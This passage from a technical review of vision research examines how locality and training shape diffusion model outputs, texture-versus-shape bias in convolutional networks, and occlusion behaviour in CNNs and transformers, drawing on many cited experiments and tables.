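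They also found mixed evidence on weight sharing. Adding shifted copies of the training images, which mimics equivariance, improved their predictions at low noise but could worsen them at higher noise. Small patches of texture look plausible almost anywhere in an image, but a large patch in the wrong place can look absurd. They also note that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same noise into nearly identical images, even when their architectures differ. Networks with attention layers, which are not translation equivariant, do this too.

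Lukoianov and colleagues write in their revised abstract that the primary role of an architecture is to capture locality patterns already present in the data. These results fit that claim for networks that could use the whole image, but it is too strong for networks with a small theoretical receptive field. Such a network has to be local even where the data favour long-range links, as in the case of the ResNet's poorly structured faces.

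### Changing the network but not the images

If the statistics of the training images determined what a diffusion model generates, different networks trained on the same images should produce similar results. Levine and Weiss (2026) tested this in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* by training several versions of one U-Net on 1,000 CelebA faces and generating images from the same starting noise. Each pooling layer in a U-Net widens the receptive field.

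| Change to the U-Net | Receptive field | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Larger | Mostly copies of training images |
| Three pooling layers (the standard version) | Standard | New and fairly realistic |
| Two pooling layers | Smaller | Highly distorted |
| Fewer channels | Standard | Blurred |
| Circular padding instead of zeros | Standard | Different faces that ignore location |

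The first three rows fit Kamb and Ganguli's theory. A wide receptive field lets the network approach the ideal denoiser, which copies training images, while a narrow one gives it too little context to assemble a face. The last two rows show that the receptive field is not the only factor. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither image statistics nor locality alone explains the results, and that a model generates good new images only if its architecture suits the images it learns.

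Their other experiments show that a network doesn't need locality to generate new images, and that locality alone isn't enough to generate good ones. Fully connected networks, which have no locality, copied the training images when their hidden layers had 1,000 units but generated new images with 500 or 100. A narrow layer restricts the network to a limited family of images, so it can't reproduce all the training images exactly. A simple denoiser that worked on local patches did not produce convincing new faces.

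They also proved that a linear denoiser generates images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. Two datasets that share these statistics would therefore give the same results, even if one contained faces and the other only noise with matching correlations. The Wiener filter's high $r^2$ shows that much of a small generated image is predictable from pairwise correlations, but the filter can't account for the structure that distinguishes a face from such noise.

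The pooling experiment does not isolate the effect of receptive field size, because a U-Net with four pooling layers usually also has more layers and weights than one with three, and so more capacity. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and found that larger networks began to memorize sooner, while larger datasets delayed memorization. Theoretical work they review predicts that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of images. The U-Net with four pooling layers was trained for 500 passes through only 1,000 faces, so it may have copied them partly because it had enough capacity to memorize them in that time.

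Marion and Wu argue that this delay largely explains why models trained on very large datasets do not copy, since training stops long before memorization begins. Architecture would then matter mainly for what a network learns before that point. They tested only U-Nets because a controlled comparison of architectures is difficult.

Changing the dilation of the kernels would test the effect of receptive field size more cleanly than changing the number of pooling layers, because dilation alters the receptive field without altering the number of weights. Training each version on several dataset sizes would then show whether a wide field causes copying or only makes it start sooner.

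## Does locality make convolutional networks rely on texture rather than shape?

A classifier that works from small patches can recognize an object's texture without using its overall shape. A texture such as elephant skin repeats, so a window 30 pixels wide holds nearly as much evidence as the whole flank. To recognize an elephant by its outline, a network has to combine edges that may lie 150 pixels apart, and in a network with small kernels such distant pixels have little influence. BagNets classify most ImageNet photographs correctly from small patches, so training puts little pressure on a network to learn harder features such as shape.

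According to this argument, both the architecture and the data make convolutional networks rely on texture. Experiments since 2018 suggest that data and training matter more than architecture, and that "texture" may not accurately describe what the networks use.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the argument famous with a test described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the colours and surface patterns of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, covering 16 categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on a category icon. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

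The score, here called shape preference, is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture.

| Viewer | Shape preference |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks' shape preference does not follow receptive field size. ResNet-50 has a much wider theoretical receptive field than AlexNet, but its shape preference was only about half as high.

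Geirhos and colleagues then rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue to the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this set, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape preference of 81%. The architecture had not changed, so small kernels do not force a network to classify by texture.

### How much comes from training

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the preference for texture to ordinary training choices. Standard training uses random crops that can contain as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a small crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its texture. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 19.5% to 28.4%, and AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet also shifted toward shape. Altering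 the colours and adding blur and noise raised shape preference further. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape preference | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
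| Changes applied to more images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many passes through the data | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The gain in shape preference came with a drop of more than 5 points in accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training, and found that shape preference and similar measures could not predict overall how well a model generalizes.

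Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

Networks trained on ImageNet also keep shape information that does not show up in their classifications. A simple classifier applied to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet identified the shape in 77.9% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, it identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Shape accuracy for ResNet-50 fell after global average pooling, which discards the positions of features. That loss comes from the architecture, but not from kernel size.

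Another experiment replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with self-attention. Shape preference barely changed, at 20.2% with self-attention compared with 23.2% with convolution. Each position could attend only to a neighbourhood 7 positions wide, so the network was still local. The result shows that convolution's fixed weights are not the cause, but locality could still be.

### Why a forced conflict can mislead

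Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test is the wrong measure of what networks rely on, because it shows only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. A network could follow the texture in such a picture because the texture is more conspicuous, yet still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. The test also leaves out colour.

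They found three faults in the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" brings along colours and pieces of outline from its source image, so a texture answer may rest on these.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A network that averages evidence over all positions therefore receives far more evidence for the texture's category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

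*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) had already provided evidence for the second fault. It removed the texture from the background of the same pictures, and every model tested then favoured shape. Shape preference was 90% to 100% when the objects were shrunk to 20% of their size and 60% to 100% for the largest objects, with the largest drop in the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Larger objects show more texture, so the balance depends partly on how much of each cue the picture contains. All the models favoured shape less on a new set of pictures, so removing the background texture does not settle the question either.

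Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score does not reflect how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. In the tests by Hermann and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of pictures and the texture in 48.4%, so its shape preference of 19.5% excludes the 40% of pictures where it named neither.

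### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape (the contours and parts of an object). To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to grey.

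Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. This time people chose from a list of words, and each photograph appeared for 0.2 seconds. The table gives accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
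| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP, with a transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

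Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while disrupting local shape reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% of the classes lost more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. Exceptions included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which have distinctive surface patterns.

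The finding is evidence against reliance on texture but not against reliance on local features. Local shape fits in a small window, and even BagNet-33 would probably do badly on the 6 × 6 shuffle, because nearly all of its 33-pixel patches would cross a seam between tiles. The 3 × 3 shuffle is the better test of whether a network uses the overall arrangement of an object's parts. ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy on that shuffle and people lost 4%, so neither needed the arrangement for most of these photographs.

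The two ResNet-50 rows show the effect of training alone. A modern recipe with longer training and stronger augmentation more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6 × 6 shuffle, from 27.6% to 61.8%. ConvNeXt, despite its 7 × 7 kernels, did no better than this retrained ResNet-50, and the plain transformer ViT did not do much better. DeiT and Swin, two other transformers, kept about 10 points more, and CLIP came closest to human accuracy. These transformers have about three times as many weights as the ResNet-50, and CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions, so the differences do not isolate the effect of self-attention. Modern training did not help every design, as EfficientNet kept only 24.0%.

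What a network relies on also depends on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on datasets from three fields, using only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. On everyday photographs, shuffling tiles did the most damage. On medical images the results varied between datasets, but removing colour usually caused a substantial loss, except on a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. On aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture did far more damage than in the other two fields, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. Networks trained on ImageNet first and then on aerial images lost up to 20% less when texture was smoothed or colour removed, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over.

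The experiment probably exaggerates the role of local shape for two reasons. Most of the 800 photographs were ones that a standard ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and shuffling creates artificial edges between tiles. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied them from shuffled images onto the unshuffled originals. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54.0% of its original level, and the full shuffle cut it to 6.9%. The edges therefore account for up to half of the loss, although copying them also interrupts some real contours.

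### Replies to Burgert and colleagues

The accuracy lost to shuffling and to smoothing can be compared fairly only if both remove a similar amount of useful information. By the metrics Burgert and colleagues used, the bilateral filter removed about half of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that such metrics can mislead. For example, shifting a picture by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores, though the object is just as recognizable.

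They replaced these scores with a measure of how well the altered images still separate into categories. For each set of images, they computed hand-designed features and a ratio $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and bent them along a grid to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which suggests they depend more on texture than on shape.

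This reverses the earlier conclusion, but the new experiment changed the alterations as well as the scale. Bending leaves no seams, and Gaussian blur softens edges as well as surfaces. In these tests, blur reduced one measure of edge similarity to 57% of its original value, so some of the loss may come from damaged local shape. Jiang and colleagues also fitted their measure of damage to the same 800 images on which they computed $J_{\text{original}}$, keeping up to 512 feature dimensions, so the originals may look more separable than they are. They say their conclusions depend on the alterations, networks, images and features they used.

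Kim and colleagues also criticize Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture, but the two groups' results partly agree. Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, which people recognized much more consistently than the cue-conflict pictures. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these pictures, where 0.5 means no preference, and 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The 0.49 result depends on the choice of categories, ten with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, so it describes a balanced test better than ImageNet.

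The dispute is partly about where texture ends and local shape begins. Fur consists of short edges, and a filter that removes them also removes some of an ear's contours. Both sides' experiments show that the networks depend heavily on fine, local detail. Some later work has adopted the distinction between preference and reliance. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports its cue-conflict result as a shift of preference towards shape, not as a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

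### Do large kernels increase shape preference?

If locality favours texture, wider kernels should favour shape. Ding and colleagues reported that their large-kernel RepLKNet had a much higher shape preference than both small-kernel networks and Swin, whose attention works within local windows. A version of RepLKNet with 3 × 3 kernels scored about the same as ResNet-152. They concluded that shape preference depends on the effective receptive field and not on whether a network uses attention. But in their kernel comparison, the 3 × 3 version was trained for 120 passes through ImageNet, while the main RepLKNet was trained for 300. If they used the same versions in the shape test, training length may explain part of the gap, since longer training raised shape preference in experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

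Finder, Amoyal and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields* by replacing only the 7 × 7 convolutions of ConvNeXt. Their layer repeatedly halves the resolution of its input and applies 5 × 5 kernels at each scale. After five halvings, a kernel spans 5 × 32 = 160 input positions along each side.

| Size of ConvNeXt | Shape preference, 7 × 7 kernels | Shape preference, wavelet layers |
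|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 21.7% | 29.2% |
| Small | 21.2% | 32.9% |
| Base | 24.5% | 35.3% |

The increase of 8 to 12 points is consistent, but the networks still favoured texture. The wavelet layer gives more weight to coarse, blurred versions of its input, which may favour shape regardless of the receptive field. *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023) similarly found that, within one family of networks, internal features held more information about shape and less about texture as kernels grew. This does not show that the networks' predictions changed.

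Across network families, larger kernels do not always come with a stronger preference for shape. According to *CAM Back Again* (2024), effective receptive fields grow from ConvNeXt to SLaK to RepLKNet, but SLaK appears to have the lowest shape preference of the three, even though its kernels are as large as 61 × 61. *UniRepLKNet* (2023) reports that its network, with kernels of at most 13 × 13, made 20% more decisions by shape than RepLKNet after both had trained on the same larger version of ImageNet.

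*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports the most tightly controlled experiment, which changed only the kernel width of a small ConvNeXt, from 3 to 51. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 81.6% on ImageNet photographs and from 28.9% to 31.8% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. If the wider kernels had switched the network from texture to shape, accuracy should have risen much more on the renditions than on the photographs.

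### The part that belongs to the architecture

The architecture matters most when the receptive field is too small to contain a shape. Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture does not predict the class. The table shows top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
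| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Limiting the receptive field to 9 pixels lowered accuracy by 23 points on ordinary photographs and by 69 on the repainted ones. No training could recover an outline that a BagNet's patches do not contain. *Shape or Texture* (2021) found the same pattern in the networks' internal features, where BagNets with smaller receptive fields had fewer units that encoded shape and more that encoded texture.

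ResNet-50 has no such limit, since each of its final units can draw on most of the image. Its small kernels probably still make local cues easier to learn, and the wavelet experiment suggests that widening them changes shape preference by about 10 points. Changing the training changed it by about 40 points in Hermann and colleagues' experiments and by almost 60 with Stylized-ImageNet. A strong texture preference in a convolutional network with a wide theoretical receptive field therefore comes mostly from its training images and augmentation, with a smaller contribution from locality.

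## Do convolutional networks and transformers decide from different parts of an image?

Convolutional networks and transformers often rely on different parts of the same image, and transformers usually cope better when something hides part of an object. In the most direct experiments, however, these differences depended more on the type of normalization in a network and how it was trained than on whether it used convolution or attention.

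### How early a transformer combines distant regions

Because convolutions are local, early units in a ResNet see only small patches of the image, while a transformer can link any two patches in its first layer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how much transformers use this ability. A self-attention layer has several parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. For each head, they computed the average distance between a patch and the patches it drew on, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mostly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads drew on the whole image.

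These transformers were trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of about 300 million images. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not develop local heads in their lower layers and were much less accurate. Transformers therefore seem to benefit from early locality too, but they have to learn it from data.

The global heads also compute different features. Groups of first-layer heads that drew on more distant patches produced outputs less similar to those of a ResNet's lower layers. Effective receptive fields grew gradually in the ResNet, but in the transformer they became global about halfway through the network. Even there, each position still depended strongly on its own patch because of the skip connections.

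To find out which of these regions the final answer needs, researchers have to remove parts of the image.

### Hiding part of the image

In the best-known test, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) cut each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches and blacked out a random selection. With half the patches blacked out, the small transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, classified only 0.1% correctly. With 90% blacked out, the larger transformer DeiT-B classified 37% correctly.

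Transformers cut their input into patches the same size as the black squares, which might have favoured them. Naseer and colleagues therefore also tried shifting the squares, changing their size, and blacking out single pixels instead. The transformers stayed ahead, though by much less when the squares were very large.

Much of the gap nevertheless comes from the black areas themselves rather than from the missing parts of the image. In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank whole photographs to 128 pixels and placed them in a corner of a black 224-pixel canvas. ResNet-50's accuracy was only 5.4%, against 62.9% for DeiT-S, even though no part of the photographs was missing.

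Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. With half of each image blacked out, their ResNet-50 shifted towards a few unrelated answers, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A convolution needs a value at every pixel, so there is no neutral way to leave out part of an image. A transformer can process only the remaining patches, and one run this way mostly kept its answer or chose a related class. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, its answers became far more stable. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast, with a ResNet-50 that assigns masked images to plausible but wrong categories.

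DeiT had an advantage here because its standard training erases random rectangles from images and uses CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested how much such training matters by attacking networks with four textured patches that covered up to 10% of the image. Under attack, ResNet-50 with basic training had 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S had 47.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

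Images of objects partly hidden by other real objects make a fairer test than images with black squares. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, collected 88,000 such images in 23 classes from videos and compared networks with 20 people. Modern convolutional networks did better than older ones, and transformers did better still, coming fairly close to people. Objects behind fences or leaves, visible only through many small gaps, were particularly hard for the convolutional networks.

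*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) also found transformers ahead when the covering was scattered over the vehicle. But two transformers with the same architecture and input size also performed differently, mainly because one had stronger augmentation and better training data. Transformers therefore do have an advantage under occlusion, but the gap of 70% against 0.1% greatly exaggerates it.

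### Counting the combinations of patches that are enough

A network can be robust to occlusion in two ways. It can gather evidence from many patches, so that losing one has little effect, or it can have several separate combinations of patches that are each enough for its decision. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) devised a way to distinguish the two in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*.

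They start from minimal sufficient explanations. Let $f(I)$ be the network's confidence in its answer for the full image $I$, and $f(N)$ its confidence in the same answer when only the patches in the set $N$ are sharp and the rest are blurred. $N$ is a minimal sufficient explanation if

$$f(N) \ge 0.9\,f(I) \quad\text{and}\quad f(n) < 0.9\,f(I)\ \text{ for every smaller set } n \subset N.$$

An image can have many such sets. Jiang and colleagues divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into a 7 × 7 grid, which allows about 560 trillion combinations of patches per image. They explored these with a beam search, which extended only the five most promising combinations at each step.

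A sub-explanation is a minimal sufficient explanation with some of its patches removed. Jiang and colleagues deleted one patch at a time until the model's confidence fell below half its original value, and counted the combinations of patches along the way.

Suppose two networks each recognize a school bus from a wheel, a row of windows, the headlights and the yellow side. In the first, blurring the wheel lowers the confidence to 75% of its original value, and blurring the headlights as well lowers it to 60%. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional. In the second, blurring any one of the four patches lowers the confidence to 20%, but the bonnet and a mirror together would also have been enough without them. This behaviour is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several combinations is enough, but each combination needs all of its patches. The first network can have up to 14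 sub-explanations from these four patches, and the second has none.

A network can behave compositionally without checking how the parts fit together. A BagNet would probably count as compositional, even though it ignores how its patches are arranged. The measure therefore does not show whether a network prefers texture or shape.

The table gives averages per image. The distilled transformers learned partly by imitating the answers of a convolutional network, a technique called distillation.

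| Network | Minimal sufficient explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations with at least 80% of the confidence | With at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
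| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 55 | 254 |

Jiang and colleagues classify ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers as compositional, and the older and newer ResNets and the distilled transformers as more disjunctive. Modern training gave ResNet-50 more sufficient sets, and smaller ones, but it raised the number of sub-explanations only from 297 to 569, far below the thousands for ConvNeXt and Swin. DeiT-S differs from the ResNets mainly at moderate confidence. At the 80% threshold, it has about as many sub-explanations as they do.

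Large sets inflate these averages. A set of 6 patches has at most 62 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of 14 has up to 16,382, so a few images with large sets probably account for much of the total. The results also vary widely between images, and in many images all the networks have similar sets.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to defining sufficiency by a share of the original confidence. If a network has only 40% confidence in its prediction for the full image, a 90% threshold counts a set of patches as sufficient at 36%, even if another class now scores 50%. This should be rare at that threshold for confident predictions, but it is a greater problem for sub-explanations, which need only half the original confidence.

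### Kernel size and normalization

ConvNeXt has no attention, but its design borrows several features from transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced it, reports that its blocks perform about as well as a transformer's when both networks have the same overall layout. This makes ConvNeXt useful for finding what causes compositional behaviour. Jiang and colleagues changed two features of ConvNeXt-T, retraining it after each change, then did the same with Swin-T.

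The first feature was reach, which they reduced by shrinking ConvNeXt's kernels from 7 × 7 to 3 × 3 and the attention windows in Swin's first two stages to 4 × 4. The second feature was normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to keep training stable. Batch normalization, standard in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately, using statistics gathered over many training images. Layer and group normalization use only the current image and rescale several channels together.

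| Network | Normalization | ImageNet accuracy | Sub-explanations with at least 50% of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 7 × 7 kernels | layer | 82.1% | 5,360 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 3 × 3 kernels | layer | 81.3% | 3,090 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 3 × 3 kernels | group | 82.0% | 7,477 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 3 × 3 kernels | batch | 80.8% | 673 |
| Swin-T, original windows | layer | 81.2% | 7,268 |
| Swin-T, smaller windows | layer | 81.1% | 4,276 |
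| Swin-T, smaller windows | group | 81.1% | 7,039 |
| Swin-T, smaller windows | batch | 80.6% | 943 |

Reducing the reach cut the number of sub-explanations by about 40% in both networks. Switching the ConvNeXt with 3 × 3 kernels from layer to batch normalization cut it by another 78%, to roughly the level of the ResNets. This second drop doesn't simply reflect smaller sets, because the two versions had minimal sufficient explanations of almost identical number and size. With group normalization, the ConvNeXt with 3 × 3 kernels had more sub-explanations than the original with 7 × 7 kernels.

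The effect of kernel size is less certain than that of normalization. Jiang and colleagues retrained some networks from three random starts, and the counts varied by about 8% for Swin-T but 34% for DeiT-S. Chance could therefore account for much of a 40% drop between single training runs, but a 78% drop in two different architectures is hard to explain by chance. The experiment also tested batch normalization only in the networks with reduced reach, so it doesn't show what batch normalization would do with 7 × 7 kernels.

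Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few channels dominate the prediction because it normalizes each channel separately. In the last block of the batch-normalized networks, the strongest channels stood out much more. If a prediction depends on a few strong channels, blurring the patch that drives one of them greatly lowers the network's confidence.

A simpler mechanism, normalization, may also contribute. Suppose two channels have the values 8 and 4 at some position, and blurring halves them to 4 and 2. Layer normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the next layer receives 1 and −1 in both cases. Batch normalization uses fixed statistics at test time, so the weakened values stay weaker.

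All these counts depend on what fills the hidden patches. A blurred fill still shows the photograph's colours and rough outlines. When Jiang and colleagues used uniform grey instead, ResNet-50's count fell only from 297 to 234, but ConvNeXt-T's fell from 5,360 to 769 and Swin-T's from 7,268 to 1,374. This reduced Swin-T's count from 24 times ResNet-50's to about six times. Swin-T's minimal sufficient explanations also shrank from 8.0 patches to 7.0, while ResNet-50's grew slightly to 7.7. The grey-fill results therefore still support the claim that transformers have more sub-explanations than older convolutional networks, but not the claim that they need more patches. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the normalization experiment with the grey fill.

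### Testing one network with another's map

Counting patches shows how much of an image a network needs, but not whether two networks need the same parts. To compare the parts, Jiang and colleagues used cross-testing, in which a heat map from one network determines which pixels a second network receives. They made the maps with iGOS++, an attribution method that searches for a small mask with a large effect on the network's confidence. Such maps may not describe a network faithfully.

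The test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the order of their scores on the first network's map. The insertion score $s$ is the second network's average confidence in the correct class over the whole process. To make networks comparable, Jiang and colleagues rescale it to $(s-b)/(t-b)$, where $b$ is the second network's average confidence on blurred images and $t$ its average on full ones. For example, a network with $b = 0.1$, $t = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ would score 0.75. The rescaled score can exceed 1 if the second network is more confident on a partly restored image than on the full one.

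| Map from | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Networks of the same kind generally scored higher on each other's maps. When Jiang and colleagues plotted all 19 networks by similarity, the older convolutional networks, the newer ones, the ConvNeXts, the transformers and the distilled transformers formed separate groups. Distillation moved transformers closer to the convolutional networks.

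The scores are also asymmetric. ConvNeXt-T scores 0.82 on the regions that ResNet-50's map picks out, but ResNet-50 scores only 0.72 on the regions that ConvNeXt-T's map picks out. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older networks use fewer features, mostly a subset of those that newer networks use. Another possible reason is that older networks, which were trained with little augmentation, perform poorly on any partly blurred image unless the blurring is especially favorable to them. The rescaling does not correct for this.

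The differences between architectures are small compared with those between copies of one architecture. Swin-T networks trained from different random starts scored 0.87 on each other's maps, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ResNet-50's map scored 0.82 on Swin-T. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the predictions of a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ResNet-50, accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three. This fits the idea that the families use different features, but averaging several copies of one architecture usually helps too.

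Kelly and colleagues compared the regions directly, using pixel sets instead of patches. Their algorithm splits the image into four parts, tests every combination with the other parts set to a constant value, and splits the useful parts further. It repeats this 20 times from different random splits, ranks the pixels, and restores them in that order until the network gives its original answer. The table shows the average share of the image restored for 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet images.

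| Architecture (three networks each) | Share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2, convolutional | 5–8% |
| EVA, transformer | 5–7% |
| ViT, transformer | 10–16% |
| ResNet-152, convolutional | 13–14% |
| Inception, convolutional | 23–25% |

This measure does not separate convolutional networks from transformers either. ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, and EVA, a transformer, needed the smallest sets of pixels. Both had first trained on images with many patches hidden, which probably helps with images that are mostly blank. Kelly and colleagues suspect that such small sets are a sign of overfitting in large networks. The sets were larger for wrong answers than for right ones, by 2.6% of the image.

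The Dice coefficient measures how much two sets of pixels overlap. It is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. The best ConvNeXt and the best ViT scored 0.30 against each other, and ResNet-152 and Inception scored 0.28. ConvNeXt and ResNet-152, both convolutional, scored only 0.16. Differences in set size explain part of these low scores, since a set covering 5% of the image and one covering 14% cannot score above 0.53. The algorithm also keeps only the highest-ranked set for each image, so two networks with little overlap might still recognize the object from each other's pixels.

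### Attention or the rest of the design?

Training can greatly change a transformer's behaviour. DeiT-S had 2,408 sub-explanations after ordinary training and 468 after distillation from a convolutional network, with the same layers and the same layer normalization. But a distilled student does not always take on its teacher's behaviour. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S and measured accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs made difficult by problems such as fog and occlusion. The teacher reached 12.2% and the student 5.2%. When the roles were reversed, DeiT-S reached 10.9% and its ResNet-50 teacher 4.5%.

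Better training closed the gap under the patch attack, but not this one. Bai and colleagues' best training recipe for ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 3.2% to 6.3%, which is about half of DeiT-S's accuracy. They concluded that the transformer's architecture, particularly its self-attention, was responsible for the gap.

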